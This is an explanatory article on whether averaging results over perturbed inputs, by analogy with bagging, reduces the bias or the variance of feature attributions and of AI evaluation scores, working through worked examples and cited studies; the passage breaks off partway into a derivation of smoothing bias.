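# Averaging over perturbed inputs to stabilise AI attributions and evaluation scores, and whether it reduces bias or variance

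## What bagging, feature attributions and evaluation scores are

People who build or check AI systems often summarise a model's behaviour in numbers. Some are used to explain a single output, by giving each word or pixel of the input a share of the credit. Others are used to grade the whole model, for instance by the share of dangerous requests it answers. Both kinds can shift a lot after a change that should hardly matter, such as altering a few pixels or rephrasing an instruction. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one language model mark the same answers under twelve versions of the marking instructions. For one of the systems tested, the share marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

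One way to deal with such a spread is to make many small changes to the input on purpose and average the results. An earlier statistical method, bagging, dates from the 1990s and also perturbs, repeats and averages. It works mostly by reducing variance. It is less clear whether the same explanation holds for a finished model with perturbed inputs, and explaining why requires some definitions.

### Attributions, scores and judges

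Feature attributions are numbers that measure how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For example, a toy spam filter might start at 0.1, add 0.5 if a message contains the word "free" and add 0.2 if it contains a link. A message with both scores 0.8. Compared with an empty message, the word gets an attribution of 0.5 and the link 0.2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) likewise formally defines an attribution as a list of contributions, one per input feature, relative to a baseline input such as an all-black image.

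The toy filter's coefficients show directly how much each feature contributes. A deep network has no such coefficients, so attribution methods estimate contributions indirectly, often from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. For language models the features are tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) notes that different methods tend to give inconsistent answers for the same input and model. A single method can also be inconsistent. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) constructed images that looked the same to a person and received the same label from the network, yet had very different attributions.

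An evaluation score is a number that summarises a model's behaviour on a test. If a model receives 400 harmful requests and gives a harmful answer to 60 of them, its harmful-response rate is 15%. An AI judge, a language model that grades another model's responses, now commonly decides which answers count as harmful. The judge receives the text and an instruction, and returns a label. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested judges with pairs of instructions that ask for the same decision in different words. In one pair, the instructions begin "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and both require a one-word yes or no.

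A perturbation ensemble is the set of results that one fixed model gives on many slightly altered versions of an input, to be averaged or otherwise combined. The best-known example for attributions is *SmoothGrad* (2017). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as adding random noise to copies of an image, computing the gradients for each noisy copy, and averaging them. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) used 50 noisy copies per image, which they describe as the prescribed setting.

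For scores, researchers usually vary the prompt. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) gave models that read images and text 15 rewordings of one safety question and averaged the 15 probabilities of "unsafe", keeping the models' weights fixed. Researchers can also vary the marking instructions given to a fixed AI judge. Zhang measured how much the scores varied in that case but left averaging them to future work.

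### Bagging in three steps

Breiman (1996) coined the name "bagging", short for "bootstrap aggregating", in *Bagging Predictors*. The method starts with a learning algorithm and a set of N training cases.

1. Draw N cases at random from the training set, with replacement, to make a new training set of the same size. Some cases will appear several times and others not at all. Repeat this to make many such sets.
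2. Run the learning algorithm afresh on each set, which gives a separate fitted model each time.
3. For a new input, average the models' predictions, or take a vote if the predictions are classes.

In a large training set, each resampled copy contains about 63% of the original cases, so the copies overlap heavily but differ enough to produce different models. Breiman's main examples were decision trees, which predict by asking a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the input. A small change in the training data can alter an early question and everything below it in the tree. Breiman made 50 copies for each classification problem and 25 for each numerical one. Subbagging, a variant, draws smaller samples without replacement, for example half of the cases each time. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, treat bagging and subbagging as versions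 of one procedure that fits a new model to each sample but allows different resampling rules.

### Bias, variance and the two things to state first

Let Z be a result, such as a score or one pixel's attribution, and let T be the target, the quantity that Z is meant to estimate. Suppose also that Z has some randomness in it. Its bias is the difference between its expected value and the target, E[Z] − T. Its variance is the expected squared distance from its own expected value, E[(Z − E[Z])²]. The mean squared error (MSE) is the expected squared distance from the target, and it splits exactly into those two parts:

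MSE = E[(Z − T)²] = bias² + variance

This follows from writing the error Z − T as (Z − E[Z]) + (E[Z] − T) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because Z − E[Z] has an expected value of zero. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (Mehta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) includes a further term for noise in the data, which matters when only noisy labels are available for comparison.

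Suppose a safety classifier scores one message's probability of being harmful under four wordings of its prompt, giving 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 (the developer's original wording) and 0.80. In a human panel, 80% call the message harmful, so the target is 0.80. If someone picks a wording at random, the expected score is 0.60, so the bias is −0.20. The variance, the average squared distance from 0.60, is 0.025. The MSE is the squared bias plus the variance, or 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.065. Averaging all four wordings gives 0.60 every time, so the variance is zero and the MSE is 0.04. The improvement comes entirely from removing the variance, and the score is still 0.20 too low.

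That verdict depends on which target is chosen. The target could be the panel's opinion, the deployed classifier's behaviour under its original wording (0.70), or its typical behaviour over the four wordings (0.60).

| Target | Bias of the average | MSE of a wording picked at random | MSE of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel, 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Original wording, 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
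| Mean over the wordings, 0.60 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |

Averaging removes the same 0.025 in every row, and the error that remains depends only on what one was trying to measure. The −0.10 in the middle row is the smoothing bias, which is the model's average output over the perturbed inputs minus its output on the original input. For this target, the output on the original wording has no error, so replacing it with the average makes the estimate worse.

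People often disagree about which quantity to estimate, even for accuracy on a test. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator can compute both from the same answers, but the uncertainty is larger for the wider population because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. The problem is worse for attributions, because there is rarely an independent record of how much a pixel "really" contributed.

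Defining a target also lets us distinguish stability from correctness. Stability is how little a result changes under a stated small change, and we can measure it without a target. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a judge that gets every item wrong in the same way under both phrasings gets a perfect score on their consistency measure.

Variance has to be defined against a stated source of randomness, just as bias has to be defined against a stated target. In the example, the choice of wording was random. Now suppose a company always uses the wording that gives 0.40, and the classifier is deterministic. Nothing is random, so the variance is zero and the bias against the panel is −0.40. If the company switches to the four-wording average, its bias shrinks to −0.20. The average is still 0.60, but the improvement now counts as a reduction in bias. I think much of the disagreement over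 whether a perturbation ensemble reduces bias or variance is about which elements are treated as random and which as fixed.

Results could also vary if one drew new test questions, retrained the model, or ran the same judge twice on an identical prompt. *TPV* (2025) distinguishes the variance that comes from retraining a network from the variance that comes from small disturbances to the weights of a single trained network. It describes retraining variance as a property of the learning algorithm, while the disturbances probe one particular solution. Perturbing inputs is a third case, but like disturbing the weights, it doesn't involve retraining.

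### What an average can remove

Suppose there are B results, each with variance V, and every pair of them has correlation r. The variance of their average is

rV + (1 − r)V/B

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the results, which consists of B variances of size V and B(B − 1) covariances of size rV. Averaging divides this total by B². Mehta and colleagues call the formula the key to the power of random ensembles.

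With V = 0.04 and r = 0.5, a single result has variance 0.04, an average of ten has 0.022, and an average of a hundred has 0.0202. Averaging more results can't bring the variance below 0.02. When r is positive, each result can be thought of as the sum of a shared part, with variance rV, and a part specific to that result, with variance (1 − r)V. The specific parts cancel as B grows, but averaging leaves the shared part unchanged because it is the same in every result.

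The size of r again depends on what counts as random. If the model and the message are fixed and the wordings are drawn independently, the results are independent too, so r is zero and the variance falls as V/B. In the example it fell to exactly zero only because the average used every wording there was. Any error that all the wordings share is then part of the bias. If the training run also counts as random, that shared error varies from one run to the next and appears in the formula as rV. In either case, averaging over more rewordings does not reduce it.

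A loss is a rule that turns a prediction into a penalty. It is convex if the penalty at any point between two predictions never exceeds the corresponding weighted average of their penalties. For any convex loss, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the loss of the average prediction is no greater than the average loss of the members, even when nothing is random. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, list squared error, absolute error and negative log-likelihood among the convex losses. Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. In the four-wording example, with the panel as target, the members' squared errors average 0.065, while the squared error of their average prediction is 0.04.

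But the wording that gave 0.80 has no error, so it beats the average. Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the average's error is no larger than the expected error of a randomly picked member, and therefore no larger than the worst member's. It doesn't guarantee that the average matches the best member, and Weng and colleagues treat any gain over the best single prompt as an empirical finding. It also doesn't guarantee that the average matches the original, unperturbed input. Developers usually care about that comparison, since the original may well be better than a typical altered copy.

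The guarantee also does not hold for classification error, which counts right and wrong decisions, because that loss is not convex. Suppose three wordings give a harmful message probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, and the filter blocks anything above 0.5. Two of the three wordings lead to the correct decision, but the average is 0.43, so the filter lets the message through.

### Refitting and not refitting

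This arithmetic applies to any set of averaged numbers, but the case for bagging depends on refitting the model. Each member of a bagged ensemble is fitted to a resampled training set, so the spread among members imitates the spread from collecting new data and training again. Breiman attributes bagging's gains to the learning procedure being unstable when retrained on new data. Soloff and colleagues likewise define stability by how far a prediction moves after removing one training case and refitting.

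A perturbation ensemble averages results from a single model that has already been trained. The spread among those results shows how much the model's behaviour varies around one input, not how it would have differed with another training set. If the model has learned from its data that some harmless phrase signals danger, every reworded prompt goes to a model with that same mistake, and the average may reproduce it.

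Any gain that does appear need not come from lower variance. *Perturb and Combine to Identify Influential Spreaders in Real-World Networks* (2018) describes a method that scores the members of a social or technical network on many randomly altered copies of the network and averages the scores. The paper reports that the method mainly reduces bias, and that it helps even with PageRank, a scoring rule considered stable, for which the usual account of bagging would predict little benefit. Bagging theory concerns refitting a model to new data, and a perturbation ensemble doesn't refit the model, so a claim that it lowers variance or bias needs a separate argument.

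## When bagging reduces variance and when it adds bias

It can be proved in a few lines that bagging lowers variance and leaves bias roughly unchanged for some predictors, as is usually claimed. But it adds bias, raises variance, or has no effect for other predictors, and the reasons are relevant to any method that perturbs and averages.

### Breiman's argument

Breiman first considers an ideal case in which someone can draw unlimited independent training sets, fit a predictor to each, and average the predictions. This average has the same bias as a single predictor but none of the variance that comes from the random draw of the training set. Its squared error is therefore lower than a single predictor's expected squared error by exactly that variance.

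In practice there is only one training set, so bagging uses resampled copies of it in place of independent sets. Breiman points out that this substitution makes the predictor less accurate. If small changes to the data produce very different predictors, averaging improves accuracy by more than the substitution reduces it. If the learning procedure is stable, there is little variance to remove, and the bagged predictor can be slightly worse than the original. Breiman's paper doesn't split the error into bias and variance, but Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, summarise its position as being that bagging reduces variance, sometimes drastically, and leaves bias about the same size.

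In Breiman's experiments, bagging cut the error rate of classification trees by between 6% and 77%, depending on the data set, and the squared error of regression trees by 21% to 46%. It did not change the error rate of nearest-neighbour classifiers on any of the six data sets. These classifiers give a new case the label of the most similar training case, so bagging can change a prediction only if that training case is missing from at least half of the resampled copies. Since each copy includes about 63% of the cases, this almost never happens with 100 copies.

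In a simulation with 60 cases and 30 candidate variables, Breiman used a regression procedure that added variables one at a time. Bagging helped most while there were still many variables to choose from, since a small change in the data could change the choice. Once nearly all of them were in the model, little was left to choose, and bagging made the predictions worse.

Unlike an average, a majority vote doesn't have the same expected output as its members, because it amplifies whichever tendency the algorithm already has. In an example of Breiman's, an input belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9, and a learning algorithm predicts class 1 for it on 60% of training sets. A single fitted model is right with probability 0.58 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). A vote over models trained on many independent training sets picks class 1 every time and is right with probability 0.9. But if the algorithm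 predicts class 1 on only 40% of training sets, a single model is right with probability 0.42 and the vote with probability 0.1.

### A threshold, worked through

Decision trees gain so much from bagging because they make hard decisions, meaning that the prediction jumps when an input crosses a cut-off. Bühlmann and Yu isolate this jump in a small example with n measurements that have true mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predictor outputs 1 if the sample mean is at or below a cut-off x, and 0 otherwise.

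For large n, the sample mean is approximately μ + σS/√n, where S is a standard normal variable representing sampling error. If we write the cut-off as x = μ + cσ/√n, then c is its distance from the true mean in standard errors, and the sample mean is at or below the cut-off exactly when S ≤ c. The predictor therefore outputs 1 with probability Φ(c), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and its variance is Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c)).

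The variance is highest at c = 0, where the cut-off equals the true mean. The output is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its variance is 1/4. More data doesn't reduce that variance, but it narrows the range of cut-offs that count as close to the mean.

Now bag this predictor. The mean of a resampled copy is approximately the original sample mean plus a new fluctuation σW/√n, where W is another standard normal variable, independent of S. The copy outputs 1 when S + W ≤ c, or in other words when W ≤ c − S. Bagging averages over many copies of the same data, so S stays fixed while W varies, and the bagged output is

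Φ(c − S)

This is a smooth function of S, whereas the original predictor had a jump. At c = 0 it equals Φ(−S). Φ(−S) is at most u exactly when −S is at most Φ⁻¹(u), which has probability u, so the bagged output is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its mean is still 1/2, so bagging adds no bias here, and its variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, a third of the original predictor's variance of 1/4.

Bagging adds some bias when c ≠ 0. The expected bagged output is the probability that S + W ≤ c, which is Φ(c/√2) because S + W has variance 2. This is closer to 1/2 than Φ(c) is. The table gives values calculated from these formulas, with bias measured against the original predictor's expected output.

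| Distance c | Variance, original | Variance, bagged | Squared bias, bagged | MSE, bagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.0833 |
| 1 | 0.1335 | 0.0557 | 0.0066 | 0.0623 |
| 2 | 0.0222 | 0.0169 | 0.0031 | 0.0200 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.0002 | 0.0026 |

Bühlmann and Yu find that bagging lowers the MSE within about 2.3 standard errors of the true mean. Beyond that, the original predictor almost always gives the same answer, and resampling adds uncertainty where there was hardly any. At three standard errors (c = 3), bagging raises both the variance and the bias, although both remain tiny.

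The measured effect of bagging also depends on the target. Bühlmann and Yu acknowledge that measuring bias against the original predictor's expected output favours that predictor. If the target is instead the correct answer, which is 1 whenever the true mean lies below the cut-off, bagging still reduces the MSE at c = 1, from 0.159 to 0.113. At c = 2 the MSE rises very slightly, from 0.0228 to 0.0231, because bagging pulls the prediction towards 1/2 and away from the correct answer.

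Real trees are harder to analyse because the algorithm also estimates where to put the cut-off, and that estimate converges more slowly than a mean. Bühlmann and Yu therefore switch to subbagging for their proofs. They also simulated trees with a single split, fitted to noisy points along a straight line. With 100 training cases, bagging lowered the MSE from 0.076 to 0.033, and subbagging with half the cases lowered it to 0.031. With ten cases, both methods lowered it by about 30%. Each further split adds another region where the prediction is unstable, so there is more to smooth in a large tree than in a small one. The sample size in subbagging controls the amount of smoothing, and smaller samples give lower variance but more bias.

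### Predictors with nothing to smooth

The sample mean is at the other extreme, because bagging doesn't change it. Each case appears once on average in a resampled copy, so the average of the copies' means is the original mean. The same is true of any predictor that is linear in this way.

Bagging helps very little when a predictor's fitted curve has kinks but no jumps. In Bühlmann and Yu's analysis, bagging barely changed the error of MARS, a regression method that fits such a curve by joining straight pieces at estimated points. On ozone measurements from Los Angeles, bagging made decision trees about as accurate as MARS without bagging, but it did not improve MARS.

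Breiman's simulation showed bagging making ordinary least-squares regression worse, even though least squares looks like the same kind of estimator as the sample mean. *Bagging Equalizes Influence* (Grandvalet, 2004) explains why. The fitted coefficients are linear in the responses but not in the full training cases, which are what bagging resamples. Grandvalet shows that the bagged coefficients are still unbiased and linear in the responses. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, ordinary least squares has the lowest variance of all such estimates when the noise is uncorrelated and has equal variance. Bagging can only match or increase that variance, so the extra error in the simulation had to be variance.

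### Curvature and bumps

For a smooth but curved estimate, bagging shifts the result in a predictable direction. For example, suppose we estimate the square of the true mean by squaring the mean of N measurements. The sample mean has variance σ²/N, so its square is too high by σ²/N on average. Resampled means vary around the sample mean in the same way, so bagging adds nearly the same amount again. *On bagging and nonlinear estimation* (Friedman and Hall, 2007) gives the resulting bias as (2 − 1/N) times the original. With 20 measurements and σ² = 4, the bias rises from 0.20 to 0.39.

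Friedman and Hall's main interest is in estimates that come from minimising a function, as most fitted models do. They picture that function as a smooth bowl with random bumps on it. The bowl is θ²/2, so its lowest point is at the true value, 0. The bumps are a function h whose position shifts by a random amount s from one data set to the next. The estimate is the θ that minimises

θ²/2 + h(θ + s)

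and it therefore solves θ + h′(θ + s) = 0. Resampling shifts the bumps by a further random amount with mean zero and variance τ². Averaging over those shifts changes the equation to approximately

θ + h′(θ + s) + (τ²/2)h‴(θ + s) = 0

If the bumps form a sine wave, the third derivative h‴ is −h′. The two bump terms then combine into (1 − τ²/2)h′(θ + s). With τ² = 0.2, bagging shrinks the disturbance by 10%, so the estimate varies less from one data set to the next. If h‴ has the same sign as h′, the extra term adds to the disturbance and the variance goes up.

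For symmetric bumps, bagging lowers both variance and MSE if the second and fourth derivatives of h at the centre have opposite signs, and raises both if they have the same sign. Asymmetric bumps, with a non-zero third derivative at the centre, add a bias because shifts to the left and to the right no longer balance. The squared mean has the same problem. Friedman and Hall describe the model as a toy, and it is much simpler than a regression tree, but it does show that averaging over bumps does not guarantee lower variance.

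Buja and Stuetzle, in *Observations on Bagging*, reach a similar conclusion for U-statistics, a broad family of estimates that average some function over single cases, pairs of cases, triples and so on. Let g be the size of the original data set divided by the size of each resampled copy, so that g = 1 in ordinary bagging. To leading order, they show that bagging changes the variance and the squared bias by

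change in variance = 2gA/N²

change in squared bias = (g² + 2g)C/N²

where A and C depend on the statistic and on the distribution of the data. A can have either sign, but C is never negative. Within this family, then, bagging often lowers the variance and sometimes raises it, while the squared bias always rises unless the statistic is linear. If the MSE improves at all, the improvement has to come from the variance.

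The sample variance computed by dividing by N is one member of the family. Ordinary bagging multiplies this estimate by 1 − 1/N. For 20 draws from a normal distribution with true variance 1, bagging reduces the estimate's own variance from 0.095 to 0.086 but raises its squared bias from 0.0025 to 0.0095, so its MSE falls only slightly, from 0.0975 to 0.0952. Under Buja and Stuetzle's condition, bagging can improve the MSE at some resample size only if the distribution's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are, exceeds 2. The normal distribution meets this condition, with a kurtosis of 3.

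### How bagging can lower bias

Whether bias always rises depends on what it is measured against. Buja and Stuetzle distinguish plug-in bias, measured against the value the same method would give with unlimited data, from estimation bias, measured against the true quantity. Their theorem concerns plug-in bias. The two can differ a great deal for trees, because a tree with a fixed number of leaves predicts in steps and cannot match a slope exactly, even with unlimited data.

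In their simulations, trees with one split learned either a step or a straight line from 800 training cases. For the step, both plug-in bias and estimation bias rose as the resamples got smaller. For the straight line, plug-in bias rose but estimation bias fell, so bagging lowered the variance and moved the average prediction closer to the truth.

Friedman and Hall found the same with larger trees. They fitted trees with 50 leaves to 5,000 cases whose true values followed a linear function of five variables. An unbagged tree had a squared bias of 0.040 and a variance of 0.249, both as fractions of that function's variance. Bagging reduced both, and the total fell from 0.290 to about 0.087. At least four fifths of that improvement came from lower variance, because eliminating the bias would have reduced the total by only 0.040.

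Buja and Stuetzle attribute the lower bias to smoothing, because averaging many step functions with steps in different places gives a smoother function. Friedman and Hall attribute it to the smaller effective size of the resamples, and write that the averaging itself has no effect on bias. That last claim is arithmetically correct, since the expected value of an average equals the expected value of one member. Any change in bias must therefore already be present in a single tree fitted to a single resampled copy. The two explanations are compatible. When each resample contains less information, the steps land in more varied places, so the expected tree is smoother, and the average of many trees approximates that expected tree.

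It is generally useful to separate the effects of perturbation and averaging. Perturbing the data can move the expected result towards the target or away from it. Averaging then removes the scatter that the perturbation produced, and also some of the original instability if the perturbation imitates the source of that instability well.

### Influence instead of variance

Grandvalet argues that bagging always evens out the influence of individual training cases, and that lower variance is a side effect. A case with high influence, such as an outlier that tilts a regression line, is missing from more than a third of the resampled training sets, so its effect on the average shrinks. This improves the result if the case was misleading and makes it worse if the case was informative.

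Grandvalet tested this by using the sample median, with and without bagging, to estimate the centre of a distribution centred on zero. He did this for 1,000 samples of 20 points, where each point came from a narrow distribution or, with probability P, from one ten times as wide. Both estimates are unbiased here, so their error comes entirely from variance.

| Share of wide points, P | Variance of median | Variance of bagged median |
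|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.061 |
| 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.068 |
| 0.2 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 0.7 | 1.121 | 1.544 |
| 1 | 6.933 | 6.143 |

The median of 20 points is the average of the 10th and 11th in order, so those two each have a weight of one half and the rest have none. Bagging spreads that weight over their neighbours in the same way in every row. When few points are wide, the neighbours carry useful information and the variance falls. At P = 0.7, only the very middle points are likely to be narrow, so bagging shifts weight onto points that are probably wide, and the variance rises by more than a third. How much the original median varies doesn't predict whether bagging helps, since it varies most at P = 1, where bagging reduces the variance.

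Grandvalet also repeated Breiman's variable-selection experiment, where bagging cut the variance from 0.7 to 0.2 and barely changed the squared bias, from 1.5 to 1.4, as expected under the standard account. The influence account is consistent with Breiman's in cases like this one, where influential points do harm, but it also explains the cases where bagging fails. In the least-squares case, bagging halved the spread of the cases' influence and still raised the variance, because the original weights were already the best available.

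### A guarantee of stability

Equal influence suggests a different kind of promise, about how far one training case can move a prediction. Soloff and colleagues prove one. They call an algorithm (ε, δ)-stable if, for every training set of n cases and every test input, removing a training case shifts the prediction by more than ε for at most a fraction δ of the cases. For subbagging with samples of size m, and p = m/n, their informal theorem gives this stability whenever

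δε² ≳ (1/n) · p/(1 − p)

The symbol ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". The predictions must lie in a bounded range and the number of resamples must be large, but there are no other conditions on the data or the learning algorithm, which may be highly unstable.

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the share of resamples that contain a given case divided by the share that don't. With half-size samples it equals 1, and for 10,000 training cases the theorem then implies that only about 1% of them, up to the constant, can move a prediction by more than 0.1. As p approaches 1 the guarantee disappears, because every resample becomes the full data set.

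The theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy, since it applies equally to a subbagged version of a very bad algorithm. It also doesn't guarantee that subbagging will make a particular algorithm more stable.

### When subbagging makes a classifier less stable

Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, found that bagging made several algorithms less stable. Their main data came from verbal autopsies, which are interviews with relatives used to work out why someone died. They trained classifiers on 6,115 cases to assign one of five causes of death, then tested them on 1,726 cases from Dar es Salaam. Each subbagged classifier combined 500 models, each fitted to half the training cases.

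To measure instability, they removed one training case, refitted the model, and checked whether each predicted cause of death changed. They repeated this for 500 different cases and averaged the results. In a much harsher test, they replaced the whole training set with a bootstrap resample, and did this 200 times.

In the first test, subbagging made unstable classifiers much more stable. It lowered the mean instability of a neural network from 0.155 to 0.011, and that of gradient boosting, which builds many small trees in sequence, from 0.159 to 0.003. However, it raised the mean instability of a decision tree from 0.002 to 0.013. In the bootstrap test, subbagging lowered the same tree's instability from 0.317 to 0.125.

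The tree's low starting value is consistent with the idea that trees are unstable. Removing one case out of 6,115 rarely moves a split, but resampling the whole data set moves many. Subbagging smooths over large changes, and this tree had almost no instability to remove under small changes.

Edelhertz and colleagues trace the increase to the random choice of resamples. Each of the 500 models sees only half the data, so the models disagree with one another far more than two trees whose training data differ by one case. Averaging the 500 models still leaves some variance from the resampling, which the original algorithm doesn't have. To check this, they repeatedly built the subbagged version of a naive Bayes classifier, another stable method, without removing any data. The instability was nearly the same as when they had removed data.

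More resamples reduce the instability only slowly. For the least stable test case, it was 0.980 with 500 resamples and 0.985 with 2,500. When two causes of death have almost equal average probabilities, a very small change in those probabilities is enough to change which one comes first. Averaging smooths the hard decisions inside the individual models but not the final one, which picks the most probable class.

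Edelhertz and colleagues quote a version of the stability theorem for a finite number of resamples, B, which adds a term of about 118/B to the 1/n term. In their experiment, the added term is 0.24, while the term from the training-set size, n, is less than 0.0002. The number of resamples therefore limits the guarantee much more than the training-set size does. The bound is a worst case, and the measured averages are much better than it requires.

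Accuracy and stability didn't always improve together. Subbagging lowered the decision tree's accuracy from 56.8% to 54.7%. For a second, heavily simplified tree, it raised accuracy from 41.4% to 49.9%, but mean instability also rose, from almost zero to 0.003. Someone who looked only at the leave-one-out test would have rejected subbagging for the second tree, despite the clear gain in accuracy.

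### Leaving out features

Feature bagging trains each model on a random subset of the features instead of varying the training cases. Random forests do something similar by considering only some of the features at each split. Models that rely on different features tend to make less similar errors, which lowers the correlation r in the variance formula for an average.

Linear regression shows the price. Suppose the features are uncorrelated in the training data, so that the coefficient of one doesn't depend on which others are in the model. Each member includes a given feature with probability q and otherwise gives it a coefficient of zero. The average over many members is then q times the ordinary least-squares coefficient. If that coefficient has true value β and variance V, its MSE changes from V to

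q²V + (1 − q)²β²

With q = 1/2 and V = 1, bagging lowers the MSE for a weak feature (β = 1) from 1 to 0.5, but raises it for a strong feature (β = 3) from 1 to 2.5. The variance falls to 0.25 in both cases, while the squared bias rises to 0.25 for the weak feature and 2.25 for the strong one.

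## What changes when the model is fixed and only its input is perturbed

When the model is not refitted, the only reason to expect averaging to reduce error is how that model responds to small changes in its input. Whether the error falls also depends on what the average is meant to estimate, so a practitioner has to decide that first.

### Three targets

The four-wording example compared one average with three targets, each of which suits a different user. An auditor who asks why a safety classifier blocked a particular message needs the classifier's output on that exact input. An evaluator who doesn't want a published score to depend on an arbitrary choice of words needs the mean output over all equivalent inputs, such as every reasonable rewording of the prompt. The operator of a content filter wants to know a fact about the world, such as whether the message is harmful.

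If random rewordings are a fair sample of all equivalent inputs, the average output over them is an unbiased estimate of the mean output over those inputs. It is usually a biased estimate of the output on the original input and of the real-world fact being estimated.

The choice of target can decide which model looks better. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared AI judges' verdicts under paraphrases of the same instruction and found that a paraphrase sometimes reversed the ranking of the evaluated models. The AI verdicts also varied more across paraphrases than the human verdicts in the paper's user study varied across annotators. A ranking from one prompt describes the judge's behaviour under that prompt, though most readers would take it to describe the models.

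An evaluator who tests several wordings of a question can summarise the results in different ways. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes reporting expected accuracy over paraphrases, a strict accuracy that measures reliable capability, and an "any" accuracy that measures latent capability. Averaging scores over perturbed inputs estimates only expected accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly in four of five wordings, its expected accuracy on that question is 0.8, its strict accuracy is 0 if every wording must succeed, and its "any" accuracy is 1 if one success is enough.

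The original wording of a benchmark question often can't be treated as a random draw from the equivalent wordings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy on the original questions with their accuracy on sets of paraphrases. Most models scored higher on the originals, and very few scored higher on the paraphrases. One possible reason is that the original questions were in the training data. Whatever the reason, averaging over paraphrases lowers the expected score. This is a bias if the goal is to reproduce the published figure, but someone who wants to know how the model handles questions in other people's words would consider it a correction.

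### The error of an average of B scores

Fix the model, the input and the target T. Let each randomly perturbed score have mean m and variance v. An average of B independent scores then has bias m − T and variance v/B, so

expected squared error = (m − T)² + v/B

B appears only in the second term, which does not involve the target. More perturbations therefore bring the average closer to m, even if m is far from the target.

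For example, a classifier might score a message 0.85 under its original prompt. Over random rewordings of the prompt, the score has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.2. This spread is realistic, since Weng and colleagues found average standard deviations between 0.16 and 0.30 across their models and benchmarks. A human panel judges the correct score to be 0.70.

| Source of the score | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
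|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| One random rewording | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.0500 |
| Average of 3 rewordings | 0.0100 | 0.0133 | 0.0233 |
| Average of 4 rewordings | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| Average of 20 rewordings | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 0.0120 |

Averaging over B independent random rewordings gives the same bias as using one, but less variance. This lowers the expected squared error by v(1 − 1/B) for any target, where v is the variance of the result from a single random rewording.

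Compared with the original wording, the average has more variance, because a deterministic model on a fixed prompt has none. An average of three rewordings is slightly worse than the original. With 20 it is clearly better, but only because the bias has gone from +0.15 to −0.10. Any gain over a fixed original that lasts as B grows has to be a change in bias, and it can just as easily be a loss. If the panel's answer had been 0.80, the original's squared error would have been 0.0025, and no number of rewordings could have brought the average's error below 0.04. (A model that samples its output at random does have some variance on a fixed prompt, but running the identical prompt several times would remove it without any rewording.)

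Published results often use one of these comparisons without pointing it out. In image classification, perturbation ensembles are called test-time augmentation. In *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, Kimura (2024) proves the squared-error case of Jensen's inequality for this method. The inequality compares the average with a randomly picked version of the image, not with the unaltered image.

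Kimura also proves that averaging B versions divides the error by B, if the versions' errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated across inputs. For a single model with independent perturbations, the covariance between two versions' errors equals the mean of (m − T)² over inputs. This is zero only if m equals T on practically every input, so the condition assumes there is no bias to begin with. Kimura acknowledges that the versions all depend on the same model, which makes their outputs very highly correlated.

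Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, do use the original input as their baseline. They consider two yes-or-no verdicts, coded as +1 and −1, one on the original image and one on an altered copy. They then average the two and measure squared error on a scale where a wrong verdict costs 1. If the original verdict has accuracy a, the altered copy's verdict has accuracy a′, and the two disagree on a share d of images, their result amounts to

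change in error = (a − a′)/2 − d/4

If the model is 80% accurate on the original images and 74% accurate on the altered copies, and its two predictions disagree on 16% of images, averaging them lowers the error from 0.20 to 0.19. If accuracy on the copies were 70%, with the same disagreement, the error would rise to 0.21. Averaging therefore helps only if the model makes different mistakes on the copies without making many more.

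The improvement in the first case is also a little misleading. When the verdicts disagree, their average is 0, which adds only a quarter as much error as a wrong verdict. But a filter must still either block the image or allow it, and if it chooses at random whenever the verdicts disagree, it is wrong 23% of the time, compared with 20% for the original.

Bai and colleagues improved accuracy by keeping a network fixed and averaging its internal features for a photograph with those for artificially generated variants, giving the photograph half the weight. On a task with five classes and one labelled example of each, one variant raised accuracy from 60.0% to 62.9%, and three raised it to 64.9%. Their baseline had no perturbation noise, so removing such noise cannot explain the gain.

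### Smoothing bias

The smoothing bias, m minus the output on the original input, has a simple approximate form when the perturbation is Gaussian noise. Let the model's output be a smooth function f of many input numbers, and add independent noise eᵢ with standard deviation s to each. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

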